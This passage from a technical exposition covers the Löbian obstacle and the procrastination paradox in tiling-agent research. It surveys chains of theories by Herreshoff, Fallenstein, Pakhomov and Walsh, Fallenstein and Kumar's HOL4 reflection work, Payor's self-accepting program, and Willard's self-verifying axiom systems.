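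Fallenstein and Soares say the informal argument for the paradox requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whatever the agent's other details. They therefore don't attribute the paradox just to the fact that a theory with its own full reflection principle is inconsistent. Two different attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, one of which uses probabilities in place of proofs, have failed because of versions of this argument.

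An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button at once. ZFC does not provide line 3, so the agent cannot justify waiting and takes its fallback action. In fact, if ZFC is consistent, it has no proof in favour of waiting. The agent runs the same program on the same input at every step, so if it found such a proof once, it would wait every time. A proof of this in ZFC only needs to trace one step of the program. ZFC would then prove that nobody ever presses the button, which contradicts the proof in favour of waiting.

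So the weakness that stops the agent from moving its program to faster hardware also stops it from putting off its task. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox also requires an endless future and an agent whose utility does not fall with delay. If there is a deadline, the last agent before it cannot pass the task on, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to wait. If each step of delay reduced the utility by a tenth, waiting would be worth at most 0.9, and no sound theory would prove that waiting is as good as pressing now.

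### A chain with no last theory

Since a consistent theory cannot prove full reflection for itself, we can try giving each successor a different theory. Let T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on be theories that contain PA, and write □_n for provability in T_n. We want each T_n to prove full reflection for T_{n+1}. An agent that uses T_0 could then approve a successor that uses T_1, which could approve one that uses T_2, and so on without end.

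The obvious way to get such a chain is to let T_n consist of PA and the axioms

∀x(□_{n+1} φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x).

Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, and there is no last one to start from, so we cannot build them one after another. Instead, we use the diagonal lemma to get a single formula that defines all the lists of axioms together. All of the theories are inconsistent, even though none of them vouches for itself.

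To see why, let C be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent", and reason in PA + C. Some T_n is consistent. It proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, so it proves C. Since T_n also contains PA, it proves everything that PA + C proves, and so PA + C is consistent. This shows that PA + C proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + C is inconsistent, so PA proves that C is false. Since PA is sound, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

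The argument used only one consequence of reflection, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Its conclusion is a special case of a theorem that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smorynski and Robert Solovay found independently. According to the theorem, if a program lists a chain of consistent theories, PA cannot prove the single statement that, for every n, T_n proves the consistency of T_{n+1}. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a new proof that relies on the same shift from one theory to the next.

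The argument fails if PA can only prove this for each n separately. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite chain of consistent theories, each of which proves the next consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* reports that the answer is yes.

### Herreshoff's chain

Marcello Herreshoff found a chain that uses this gap between each n and all n. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let T_n consist of PA and the axioms

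ψ(n) → ∀x(□_{n+1} φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x).

We assume from here on that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) is true for each particular number n, and PA can prove it by a direct check of the proof that n codes, if there is one. T_n therefore proves full reflection for T_{n+1} without the condition. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would prove ZF consistent. So PA cannot prove that every theory in the chain proves full reflection for the next, and the argument against the obvious chain does not apply.

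To show that these theories are consistent, we consider what they would be if ZF were inconsistent. Let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. PA proves that ψ(m) is false, so the extra axioms of T_m add nothing, and T_m is just PA. Then T_{m−1} is PA with full reflection for PA, T_{m−2} is one rung higher on the soundness ladder, and T_0 is on rung m. This reasoning can be formalized in ZF, which also proves that every finite rung of the ladder over PA is sound. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent.

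If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and from that ZF could prove its own consistency. ZF would then be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, contrary to our assumption. So T_0 is consistent. The later theories are consistent too, because if T_{n+1} were inconsistent, T_n would prove that T_{n+1} is both consistent and inconsistent.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) uses the same kind of argument for a related chain and notes that Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound, since each proves that ZF is inconsistent.

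The proof uses Σ1-soundness. A theory is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 sentence or, equivalently, if it stays consistent when we add any true Π1 sentence. Let D be the sentence "ZF is consistent, and some theory in the chain is Σ1-sound".

1. Reason in PA + D, and let T_n be a Σ1-sound theory in the chain.
2. The consistency of ZF is a true Π1 sentence, so T_n remains consistent when we add it as an axiom.
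3. T_n proves that T_{n+1} is Σ1-sound. With the added axiom it therefore proves D.
4. So PA + D is consistent.

Thus PA + D proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA refutes D. That is, PA proves that if ZF is consistent, no theory in the chain is Σ1-sound. But each T_n proves that T_{n+1} is Σ1-sound, so each T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent.

T_n can also check the numbers up to n one by one and prove that none of them codes a contradiction, so it proves that there is a contradiction after n. T_100, for example, proves that there is one after 100. T_0 even proves that the chain of trust ends, since ψ fails at the first contradiction. According to T_0, the chain is an ordinary descent of the soundness ladder from some very high rung.

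Agents that use these theories never press the button. Suppose the agent at step n reasons in T_n and waits if it finds a proof that a later agent will press. By reading the source code, it can prove that the next agent will either press or have a proof in T_{n+1} that someone presses after that. T_n also proves that the conclusion of such a proof is true. So every agent proves that a later one will press, and waits, even though its axioms are consistent. These agents can't use the check that protected the ZFC agent, because each has a different theory, and running one does not settle what all the others do.

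### Every such chain is unsound

Replacing ψ with a better condition would not help, because Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that every arithmetically definable chain in which each theory proves full reflection for the next is unsound. Definable here means that a single formula expresses "T_n proves φ" for all n and φ. This is a mild assumption for agents, since an agent needs a program to work out its successor's axioms before it can build the successor.

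A short proof turns the story of the button into a formula. By the diagonal lemma there is a formula B(n) for which PA proves, for all n,

B(n) ↔ ¬□_{n+1} ∃j>n B(j).

We can read B(n) as "agent n presses the button", where the agent presses unless T_{n+1} proves that a later agent will.

1. Reason in T_n. If B(n) holds, then B(j) holds for some j ≥ n.
2. If B(n) does not hold, then T_{n+1} proves that B(j) holds for some j > n. By reflection for T_{n+1}, this is true.
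3. So T_n proves that B(j) holds for some j ≥ n.
4. The same goes for T_{n+1}, which therefore proves that B(j) holds for some j > n.
5. But B(n) states that T_{n+1} does not prove this. So B(n) is false.
6. This is the case for every n, so what T_n proves in line 3 is false.

Every theory in the chain is therefore unsound. The proof uses only the diagonal lemma and each theory's trust in the next, without Gödel's theorem or the derivability conditions.

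If a program can list the axioms of all the theories, T_0 also contains all the later ones. Suppose T_{n+1} proves φ. Then PA proves □_{n+1} φ, and so does T_n, so T_n proves φ by reflection. Each theory therefore proves everything the next one does. If the theories are consistent, each also proves more than the next, since T_n proves the consistency of T_{n+1} and T_{n+1} does not. So the theories get weaker at every step, as they did in the descent from T(7), although here the numbering goes up.

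An agent might move from T_0 to T_1, even though T_0 proves everything that T_1 does, because an agent with T_0 can approve a successor that uses T_1 but not one that uses T_0. If the availability of a stronger theory counted against using T_1, it would count against using any sound theory, including PA, because adding a consistency statement always makes a sound theory stronger.

### How much trust is too much

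The proof uses only part of full reflection. If a program lists the chain, B(n) is a Π1 statement, since it means that no number codes a certain proof. "Some B(j) holds" is then a Σ2 statement, meaning it has the form "there is a number m such that every number passes a computable test involving m". So if no theory in an infinite chain has false Σ2 theorems, and each theory proves that the next has none, then no program can list the chain. Pakhomov and Walsh also proved this, using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

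They also showed that the result is the best possible, because such a chain does exist for Σ1 statements. The nth theory in the chain adds an axiom about a number p to a weak theory of arithmetic. The axiom states that p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in PA with induction restricted to Σ2 formulas, and that one can repeat a limited form of reflection p − n times, a count that falls by one with each theory. No such p exists, because the restricted version of PA is sound. Each theory can rule out any particular number as the value of p, so the nth theory proves that p is greater than n and that at least one step remains. Although the axiom is false, it has no false Σ1 consequences.

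The theories can even be entirely sound if there is less trust between them, as in Fallenstein's chain, where each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 sentences.

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* asks whether infinite chains become possible at the Σ2 level if the program that lists them may change each of its answers finitely many times. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) points out a difficulty in stating questions of this kind. When an ordinary program lists the chain, each theory can verify the computation that identifies the next theory. Otherwise, one first has to decide what it means for a theory to prove something about "the next" one.

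### Yablo's paradox

The formula B resembles a paradox that Stephen Yablo devised to show that paradoxes need not involve self-reference. *Theoremizing Yablo's Paradox* (2014) gives a version with an infinite list of sentences Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, ..., where each Y_n states that Y_k is untrue for every k > n.

Suppose Y_n is true. Then all the sentences after it are untrue, including Y_{n+1}. But all the sentences after Y_{n+1} are also untrue, which is what Y_{n+1} states, so Y_{n+1} is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list is true. But then every sentence after Y_0 is untrue, which makes Y_0 true after all.

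We can rephrase Y_n as "it is not true that some Y_k with k > n holds". If we replace "it is not true that" with "T_{n+1} does not prove that", we get B(n). This removes the contradiction, because a theory may prove something that is not true. All the B(n) are false, but the theories prove that one of them holds.

If a program lists the chain, each theory also refutes B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on individually, because for each j it can verify that T_{j+1} has the proof ruled out by B(j). Each theory is therefore ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a property and also proves, of each number, that it does not. PA + □⊥ is also ω-inconsistent. Each agent can thus prove that somebody presses the button, and can also prove for any given step that nobody presses it at that step.

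*Sometime a Paradox, Now Proof* (2019) mentions that Yablo himself called his paradox the ω-liar. Halbach (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, describes a family of similar paradoxes, most of which lead to ω-inconsistency, or only to the lack of a standard model, rather than to a contradiction. One is Albert Visser's theorem on infinitely descending hierarchies of truth predicates. *Enayat Theories* (2019) remarks that Visser's argument becomes Yablo's paradox if one ignores the indices. Another is Vann McGee's 1985 result that a broad family of theories of truth is ω-inconsistent. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, derives it from Löb's theorem, so the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle have much the same source.

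Replacing truth with provability does not cause a problem by itself. Leach-Krouse (2011) rewrote Yablo's sentences using provability in a single formal system, without assuming that whatever a system proves is true. The resulting sentences are undecidable, and they relate to the system's consistency in roughly the same way as Gödel's unprovable sentence does. The problem arises when each theory must also include the principle that whatever the next one proves is true.

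### Trust that always runs out

The theorem about B(n) does not cover chains that arithmetic cannot define. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that for a stronger kind of trust there are no infinite chains of any sort. Their theories are written in the language of second-order arithmetic, which can quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers. The base theory, ACA_0, proves the same statements about numbers as PA. A Π^1_1 statement has the form "every set of numbers has this arithmetical property". For example, the statement that a given ordering has no infinite descending sequence is Π^1_1. A theory is Π^1_1-sound if all its Π^1_1 theorems are true.

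Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no infinite sequence of Π^1_1-sound theories, each with a computable list of axioms and containing ACA_0, in which every theory proves that the next is Π^1_1-sound. The proof works in ACA_0 + E, where E is the sentence "there is such a sequence", and again shifts the sequence by one place.

1. Take a sequence T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on of the kind that E describes.
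2. If we remove T_0, what remains is still a sequence in which every theory proves the next one Π^1_1-sound. Let F be the sentence stating that a sequence like this starts from T_1. F is true, and it has the form "there is a set of numbers such that …".
3. A Π^1_1-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of this form, since otherwise it would prove the sentence's negation, a false Π^1_1 statement. So T_0 + F is consistent.
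4. T_0 proves that T_1 is Π^1_1-sound. Together with F this gives E, with T_1 now in first place.
5. So ACA_0 + E is consistent.

ACA_0 + E proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and ACA_0 refutes E. The argument doesn't require a program or a formula that defines the sequence, because in this language one can state that a set coding the sequence exists. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) gives a later version of the theorem, over a stronger base theory, that also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list.

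Pakhomov and Walsh wanted to explain why the theories mathematicians use in practice seem never to form infinite descending sequences in consistency strength, although artificial theories can. When someone shows that one theory proves another consistent, they can often also show that it proves the other Π^1_1-sound, and the ordering based on Π^1_1-soundness has no infinite descending sequences.

One can therefore assign each of these theories an ordinal, its reflection rank, which is greater than the rank of any Π^1_1-sound theory that it proves to be Π^1_1-sound. For theories above a certain modest strength, this rank equals the standard measure of strength, the limit of the lengths of the well-orderings that the theory can prove to be well-orderings. Adding Π^1_1 reflection to ACA_0 α times in succession gives a theory of rank α.

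Suppose the first agent in a line has a Π^1_1-sound theory, and each agent approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor's theory is also Π^1_1-sound. The rank then falls with each successor, like the number in T(7), so the line eventually ends, whichever theories the agents choose.

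## Unlimited chains of successors through restricted trust

A line of agents must end if each agent has to prove its successor's theory Π^1_1-sound. If each must instead prove full reflection for the next theory, the line can continue forever, but its theories are unsound whenever arithmetic can define them. An endless line of sound theories is possible only if each agent's trust in its successor is more limited. In December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found such a line, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Other constructions limit how many steps the trust covers, or change what an agent has to prove about its successor.

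### Trust in consistency alone

Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, much as in Herreshoff's chain. In the chain that Fallenstein describes, T_n consists of PA and a single axiom:

ψ(n) → ¬□_{n+1} ⊥

We assume that ZFC is consistent. As in Herreshoff's chain, each T_n then proves the condition ψ(n), and so proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, although PA cannot prove this for all n at once. The proof that the theories are consistent also works here, with the consistency ladder replacing the soundness ladder. If ZFC were inconsistent and m coded its first contradiction, T_m would be PA, T_{m−1} would be PA+1, and T_0 would be PA+m. ZFC proves that PA+m is consistent for every m, so it proves that T_0 is consistent if ZFC is inconsistent. The earlier argument then shows that every T_n is consistent.

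Each T_n is therefore sound, because its only axiom beyond PA is true if T_{n+1} is consistent, which we have just shown. This argument does not work for Herreshoff's chain, where the axioms of each theory are true only if the next theory is sound. The next theory's soundness depends in turn on the theory after it, and so on without end.

Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) can instead be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T_0, so the appeal to ZFC is not essential. If T_0 were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to some rung PA+m, which would then be inconsistent too. Anyone who accepts the finite rungs of the consistency ladder can therefore accept the whole chain.

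The theories again get weaker along the chain, because T_n can rely on the extra axiom of T_{n+1}, which is a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein points out that the loss is small by the usual measure of strength, a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. These ordinals never rise along the chain, and they cannot fall infinitely often, so from some point on they are all equal. He conjectured that every T_n has the same ordinal as PA. He was right by the standard measure, because adding true Π1 axioms does not change a theory's ordinal, just as it adds no provably total functions. An agent in this chain gives up a consistency statement at each step but can still do ordinary mathematics.

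### "Never" and "eventually"

Since T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, it also proves reflection for the Π1 statements of T_{n+1}. It does not prove reflection for Σ1 statements with a free variable. If it did, it would prove Goodstein's theorem, by the same argument that worked for full reflection over PA, but T_n is PA with one true Π1 axiom, which is not enough to prove that theorem.

To approve a successor, an agent with goal G needs to prove

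∀b(□_{n+1}(b → G) → (b → G)),

where b says that the successor takes a certain action. A computer can check whether it does, so b → G is a Π1 statement whenever G is. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. Suppose that the world is computable and that only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time t. Then a computer can check whether the world still exists at time t, and "the world is never destroyed" is Π1. The successor acts only on proofs in T_{n+1} that its action leads to this goal. T_n proves that such conclusions are true, so the parent approves the successor, which can approve the next one for the same reason.

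The goal "somebody eventually presses the button" is Σ1. The parent can still prove that its successor will either press the button or have a proof in T_{n+1} that somebody presses it later. But the parent cannot rule out that T_{n+1} is consistent but proves something false, as PA + □⊥ does, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button itself.

That is a good outcome when the agent can reach the button. If only its successor will be able to reach it, the agent cannot use this general argument to entrust the task to the successor, and has to work out what the successor will do. A deadline removes this difficulty. A computer can check whether somebody presses the button within a thousand steps, so this goal is Π1 and the agents can pass it on. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and an agent that doesn't care when the button is pressed has no reason to prefer one deadline to another.

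### Discounted utility

Agents with utilities have to compare two infinite futures, which at first does not look like a Π1 matter. Fallenstein and Soares show that it becomes one if later rewards count for less. Let A_t be the expected utility received at step t after the action under consideration, and F_t the expected utility at step t after the fallback. Both lie between 0 and 1. The discount factors γ_0, γ_1, γ_2 and so on are positive numbers with a finite sum c. The suggester has to prove

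γ_0·A_0 + γ_1·A_1 + γ_2·A_2 + … ≥ γ_0·F_0 + γ_1·F_1 + γ_2·F_2 + …

They replace this inequality with infinitely many simpler ones. For all numbers M and N,

(γ_0·A_0 + … + γ_M·A_M) + (γ_{M+1} + γ_{M+2} + …) ≥ γ_0·F_0 + … + γ_N·F_N.

The left side is the most that the action could be worth, given its first M + 1 steps, because it assumes the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side is the least that the fallback could be worth, given its first N + 1 steps. If the original inequality holds, so do all the simpler ones, because the left side can only overestimate the action's value and the right side can only underestimate the fallback's. Conversely, both errors approach zero as M and N grow, so the simpler inequalities together imply the original one.

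The infinite sum on the left equals c minus the sum of the first M + 1 discount factors. If c, the discount factors and the expected utilities are rational numbers that a program can compute, a computer can check each inequality, so the whole statement is Π1. An agent that uses T_n can then prove that if a later agent finds a proof of such a comparison in T_{n+1}, the comparison is true. The earlier argument for approving a successor therefore works. The utilities depend on what later agents do, so they can be computed only if those agents eventually stop searching for proofs.

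In the button example, suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the reward is 1 at the step when somebody presses the button. Pressing now is worth 1/2. If nobody has pressed the button by the end of the second step, waiting can be worth at most 1/4, so one of the inequalities fails. If somebody presses it at the second step, that is worth 1/4, and by the end of the third step the total can be at most 1/4 + 1/8, which is also less than 1/2. A sound theory therefore never proves that waiting is as good as pressing.

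Without discounting, a chain of agents that waits forever never reaches a step where its failure is certain, because an agent might still press the button at the next step. Discounting makes this failure apparent after finitely many steps.

This depends on requiring only that the action be at least as good as the fallback. The claim that the action is strictly better is a Σ1 statement, because a long enough stretch of the two futures would reveal the difference. A Gödel machine requires proof that a rewrite is strictly better. From this chain, it could conclude that its successor's rewrites do no harm, but not that they improve anything.

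### A theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein also found a way for parent and successor to use exactly the same theory. He adds a new symbol κ to the language of PA. It stands for a natural number, but no axiom fixes which one. The theory T_κ consists of PA and the axioms

κ > 0 → ∀x(□_{T_κ} φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ−1)), for each formula φ.

If T_κ proves a statement φ about κ, and κ > 0, the axiom lets us conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the sentence we conclude differs from the sentence the theory proves. If φ does not mention κ, the two sentences are the same, but the condition κ > 0 still prevents the theorem from applying.

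The axioms are true whatever number κ is, which we can show by induction.

1. Let κ be 0. Then the condition κ > 0 is false, so the added axioms hold trivially, and the axioms of PA are true anyway.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is k. Then everything that T_κ proves is also true when κ is k.
3. Now let κ be k + 1. The added axioms state that whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of κ − 1, which is k. By line 2 this is correct, so all the axioms are true when κ is k + 1.

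It follows that T_κ is consistent. T_κ also does not prove κ > 0, since its axioms are true when κ is 0. If it did, it would prove its own consistency.

An agent can use T_κ if its goal concerns a number of steps. Suppose it takes an action only if it has a proof in T_κ that the world will then stay safe for the next κ steps. If it is considering an action that leaves an identical agent in charge, it can reason in T_κ as follows.

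1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the world is safe during the present step, as the agent can check directly.
3. At the next step, the successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T_κ that the world will then stay safe for κ steps.
4. By the axiom, the world will in fact stay safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
5. Together with the present step, this makes κ steps.

The successor can use the same argument with the same theory, so the design repeats forever without losing any axioms. We can also conclude that the world stays safe forever, because what the agent proves is true for every value of κ and therefore covers any number of steps. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because it would have to know that the theorems of T_κ are true for every κ, which would include knowing that T_κ is consistent.

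In a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (Squark, 2014), Soares explained how such an agent sees its own future. As far as the agent can tell, its successors might be using an inconsistent theory after step κ, but this doesn't matter to it because its goal does not extend beyond that step. It also learns nothing about κ as time passes, so it never reaches a step at which it has to stop building successors.

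This approach requires the designers to divide the goal into separate time steps. "Never destroy the world" divides easily. But if the button goal is written as "if κ > 0, somebody presses the button within κ steps", the agent has to press the button at once, because what it proves must be true when κ is 1.

### Ordinals in place of the number

Squark proposed letting κ stand for an ordinal so that the agent could prove that its line of successors is infinite. An agent that could verify that κ is at least ω would no longer have to think of the line as finite. Squark later added a notice that the construction is wrong. The argument for T_κ replaces κ with κ − 1, but a limit ordinal such as ω has no predecessor.

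Soares had raised a different doubt, that simply replacing numbers with ordinals would add little, because agents that count down through the ordinals still take only finitely many steps, as on the soundness ladder. He also reported that Fallenstein had a more elaborate version with ordinals, which allows goals such as "do this eventually, but you may wait a while before setting a deadline". Setting the deadline is like the first step down from T(ω), where the agent must choose a finite number. This version still doesn't allow the plain goal "do this eventually", for reasons that Soares connects with the procrastination paradox.

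A variant with ordinary numbers survived. The agent can ask an outside device whether κ is greater than some number n, and after the device answers yes, the agent may act on a proof that assumes κ is greater than n. The device always answers yes. The designers no longer have to divide the goal into time steps, but Squark conceded that the agent may procrastinate. The suggested remedy is to use only goals whose failure always shows after finitely many steps. Discounted utilities have this property, as do the Π1 goals of the consistency chain.

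### An implementation in a theorem prover

All these arguments were made on paper. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out a related one in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they did this because researchers who work only on the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

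Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish "outer HOL", the logic in which HOL4 works, from "inner HOL", a description of that logic inside it. Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. To conclude that the outer counterpart of a proved sentence is true, one needs a model in which the sentences of inner HOL mean the same as their outer counterparts. Outer HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists and use it to build the model. Their program takes a sentence, works upward from its smallest parts, and produces a proof that the inner and outer versions agree.

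This gives reflection only once, since the proof in inner HOL may not use the assumption about the cardinal. To repeat the step, they introduce a statement LCA(t), which says that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals nested inside one another. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with any new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and all versions that it allows to replace it, behave safely for t updates. For every version v, they prove:

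if inner HOL proves ∀t(LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)), then ∀t(LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v)).

The extra cardinal provides the model in which the other t exist. Suppose that the system installs a new version v only if v comes with a proof of ∀t(LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)). We want to show that the system is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 nested cardinals. Installing v uses one update, so v only has to be safe for the remaining t, and the principle provides this. The extra cardinal is therefore offset by the update already used. The system thus meets the condition it sets for its replacements, and a new version may have a different replacement mechanism as long as it also meets the condition.

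The variable t plays the role of κ. Fallenstein and Kumar call the method model polymorphism because it uses a slightly different model for each t. To conclude that the system is safe for every number of updates, one has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Adding to ZFC the assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists is enough for this. Mahlo cardinals are a still larger kind of cardinal that set theorists often work with. This assumption is much stronger than what the consistency chain requires.

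The next goal was a complete agent. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) uses Botworld, a grid world whose robots can inspect, program, build and destroy one another. The task is to construct a suggester–verifier robot that can turn itself into another provably safe robot of the same kind. By then, Kumar and Fallenstein had formally described Botworld and designed the agent, but had completed only part of the proof that it works.

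The difficulties that Kumar and Fallenstein list do not show a flaw in the logic. One is the size of the proofs. Each proof from the suggester has to define Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism inside the inner logic, and the time their 2015 software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. Another is that the agent has to run a suggester whose code it receives as data, and how to do this in a verified way was still a research question. For the time being, they pasted the suggester's code into the agent. They thought the project possible but harder than expected, and estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools they relied on.

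### Proving that a proof will exist

Another approach keeps the theory and changes what the parent has to prove. James Payor (2025) does this for a small problem in *Working through a small tiling result*. Somebody asks a program either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts as its successor another program whose source code it can read. The program should take the chocolate and accept a broad range of successors, but no program in any chain of successors may refuse the chocolate.

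A program is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. An obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if a theory T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, this program is good, but T cannot prove that it is, so the program does not accept itself. T would have to prove, for every Y, that if T proves Y is good, then Y is good. When Y refuses the chocolate, this amounts to proving that T is consistent.

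Payor replaces "good" with a property Good* that the diagonal lemma provides:

Good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, T proves Good*(Y).

The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves Good*(Y). To accept itself, it has to prove that it takes the chocolate and that T proves Good*(Y) whenever the program accepts Y. Both are true by construction, so it needs no reflection principle. Anyone who trusts T can then reason through any chain from the first program onward. The first program takes the chocolate, and T proves that the second has the property Good*. The second therefore has this property and also takes the chocolate, and the same holds for the third.

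T cannot follow the chain in this way, because it cannot pass from "T proves Good*(Y)" to Good*(Y). The program can therefore prove that each successor will come with a proof, but not that the chocolate is safe with them. Good* is still better than the formula ψ that made every action acceptable, since it requires each program to take the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, all solutions of the definition are provably equivalent. This led a reader of Payor's post to withdraw an objection that the definition might have many solutions, so that a program would trust only copies with the same one.

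The new program accepts every successor that the obvious design accepts, and also that design itself. But it rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves that T proves Good*(Y). Accepting that program would require T to derive "T proves Good*(Y)" from "T proves that T proves Good*(Y)", which is again an instance of reflection. Payor therefore calls the method brittle, since it works only when the successor searches for proofs in just the expected way. He traces the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

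*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an earlier post on the same problem, uses a counter instead. A program loses if it refuses the chocolate or accepts a successor that loses. Program X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. X also never loses. It takes the chocolate, so it could lose only by accepting some Y that loses one step sooner, but PA has proved that Y does not, and PA is sound.

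Working software already uses conditions that compare a new version with the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. This condition is safe, but it excludes sound checkers that can prove more. In Amin's 2026 system, programs run on a tower of interpreters, and each interpreter can be changed from the level below it. A change needs a computer-checked proof that it only extends the interpreter's existing behavior. The system accepts a rule that lets a number be applied to other numbers to multiply them, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, subject to the rules one level up. No level has to check changes to its own rules, but each needs another level above it. Amin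 lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

### What each construction gives up

The wishes in the table are those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

| Construction | Theory used | Goals covered | Soundness | Wishes met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency chain | A slightly weaker theory for each successor | Π1 goals, such as never destroying the world | Sound if ZFC is consistent | Endless successors, but with some weakening; reflective trust for Π1 conclusions |
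| The same chain with discounted utility | As above | Doing at least as well as the fallback, if utilities are computable | As above | As above |
| T_κ | The same theory throughout | Goals that divide into time steps | True for every value of κ | Indefinite tiling; reflective trust with κ lowered by one |
| Model polymorphism in HOL4 | HOL throughout, with proofs that assume t nested cardinals | Safety through t updates | Depends on t nested cardinals existing for every t | Indefinite tiling; reflective trust at the cost of one more cardinal |
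| Payor's program | The same theory throughout | Conditions that each program in the line can meet by itself | Sound if T is | Indefinite tiling |

None of these approaches fully provides naturalistic trust, which requires an agent to judge its successors as it would judge any machine it came across. An agent at T_n in the consistency chain can rely on the Π1 conclusions of a stranger who uses a later theory in the chain, but not on those of a stranger who uses T_n. T_κ comes closer, since a stranger who uses T_κ gets the same trust as a successor. Payor's program checks which successors a program would accept, so it doesn't help when a stranger affects the goal other than through the successors it accepts.

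Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described their solutions as technical methods that only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. The axioms are strange if read as an agent's beliefs. In the consistency chain, an agent's reason to trust its successor depends on whether some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, a question unrelated to the successor. An agent that uses T_κ behaves as if its own reasoning might become worthless after a definite number of steps. Squark calls this a delusion, since the designers know that the reasoning stays good forever. Abram Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, doubts the approach of proving a safety statement for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the system as a whole, including that those properties carry over to its successors, and then examine what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true.

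## Trust through probability or a different logic

All the constructions so far use classical logic and theories that contain at least PA. Löb's proof also needs a sentence S that refers to its own provability, the three derivability conditions P1 to P3, and the assumption □A → A. A logic without one of these may avoid the theorem. Other researchers have kept classical logic and replaced proofs with probabilities.

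### A theory that proves its own consistency

By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that contains PA becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, found weaker theories that remain consistent with such an axiom. Instead of addition and multiplication, they use seven functions whose values never exceed the largest input, including subtraction, division and the logarithm. They prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, translated into this vocabulary. But the theories whose added axiom covers ordinary proofs cannot prove that every number has a successor.

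Löb's proof fails at the steps that use P2 and P3, because both generally lead to proofs with larger code numbers than the ones they start from. If a theory can't prove that larger numbers exist, it can't prove that these proofs exist.

Willard's theories can't be strengthened much. Some of them prove that any two numbers have a sum, but their consistency proofs cover only proofs that use no lemmas. Robert Solovay showed that if a consistent theory proves PA's translated Π1 theorems and also proves that every number has a successor, it cannot rule out an ordinary proof of 0 = 1 from its own axioms.

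In PA, the consistency of a theory implies reflection for its Π1 statements, but that argument fails here too. Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem showing that even these theories cannot prove reflection for all their Π1 statements. They can prove a slightly weaker principle, that if they prove every number has some property, then every "tangible" number has it. In one version, a number is tangible if some number exceeds it by at least two, so if there were a largest number, only the last two would not be tangible. The theories prove full reflection for Σ1 statements.

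An agent with these axioms could rely on an identical agent's proof that a bad event never happens, at least for all tangible times. However, it would have to give up most of its arithmetic and could not even prove that every number has a double. Willard, who had people rather than machines in mind, offers the theories as a partial answer to how people find the energy to prove theorems when no conventional axiom system can assume its own consistency.

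### Acting on what is assertible

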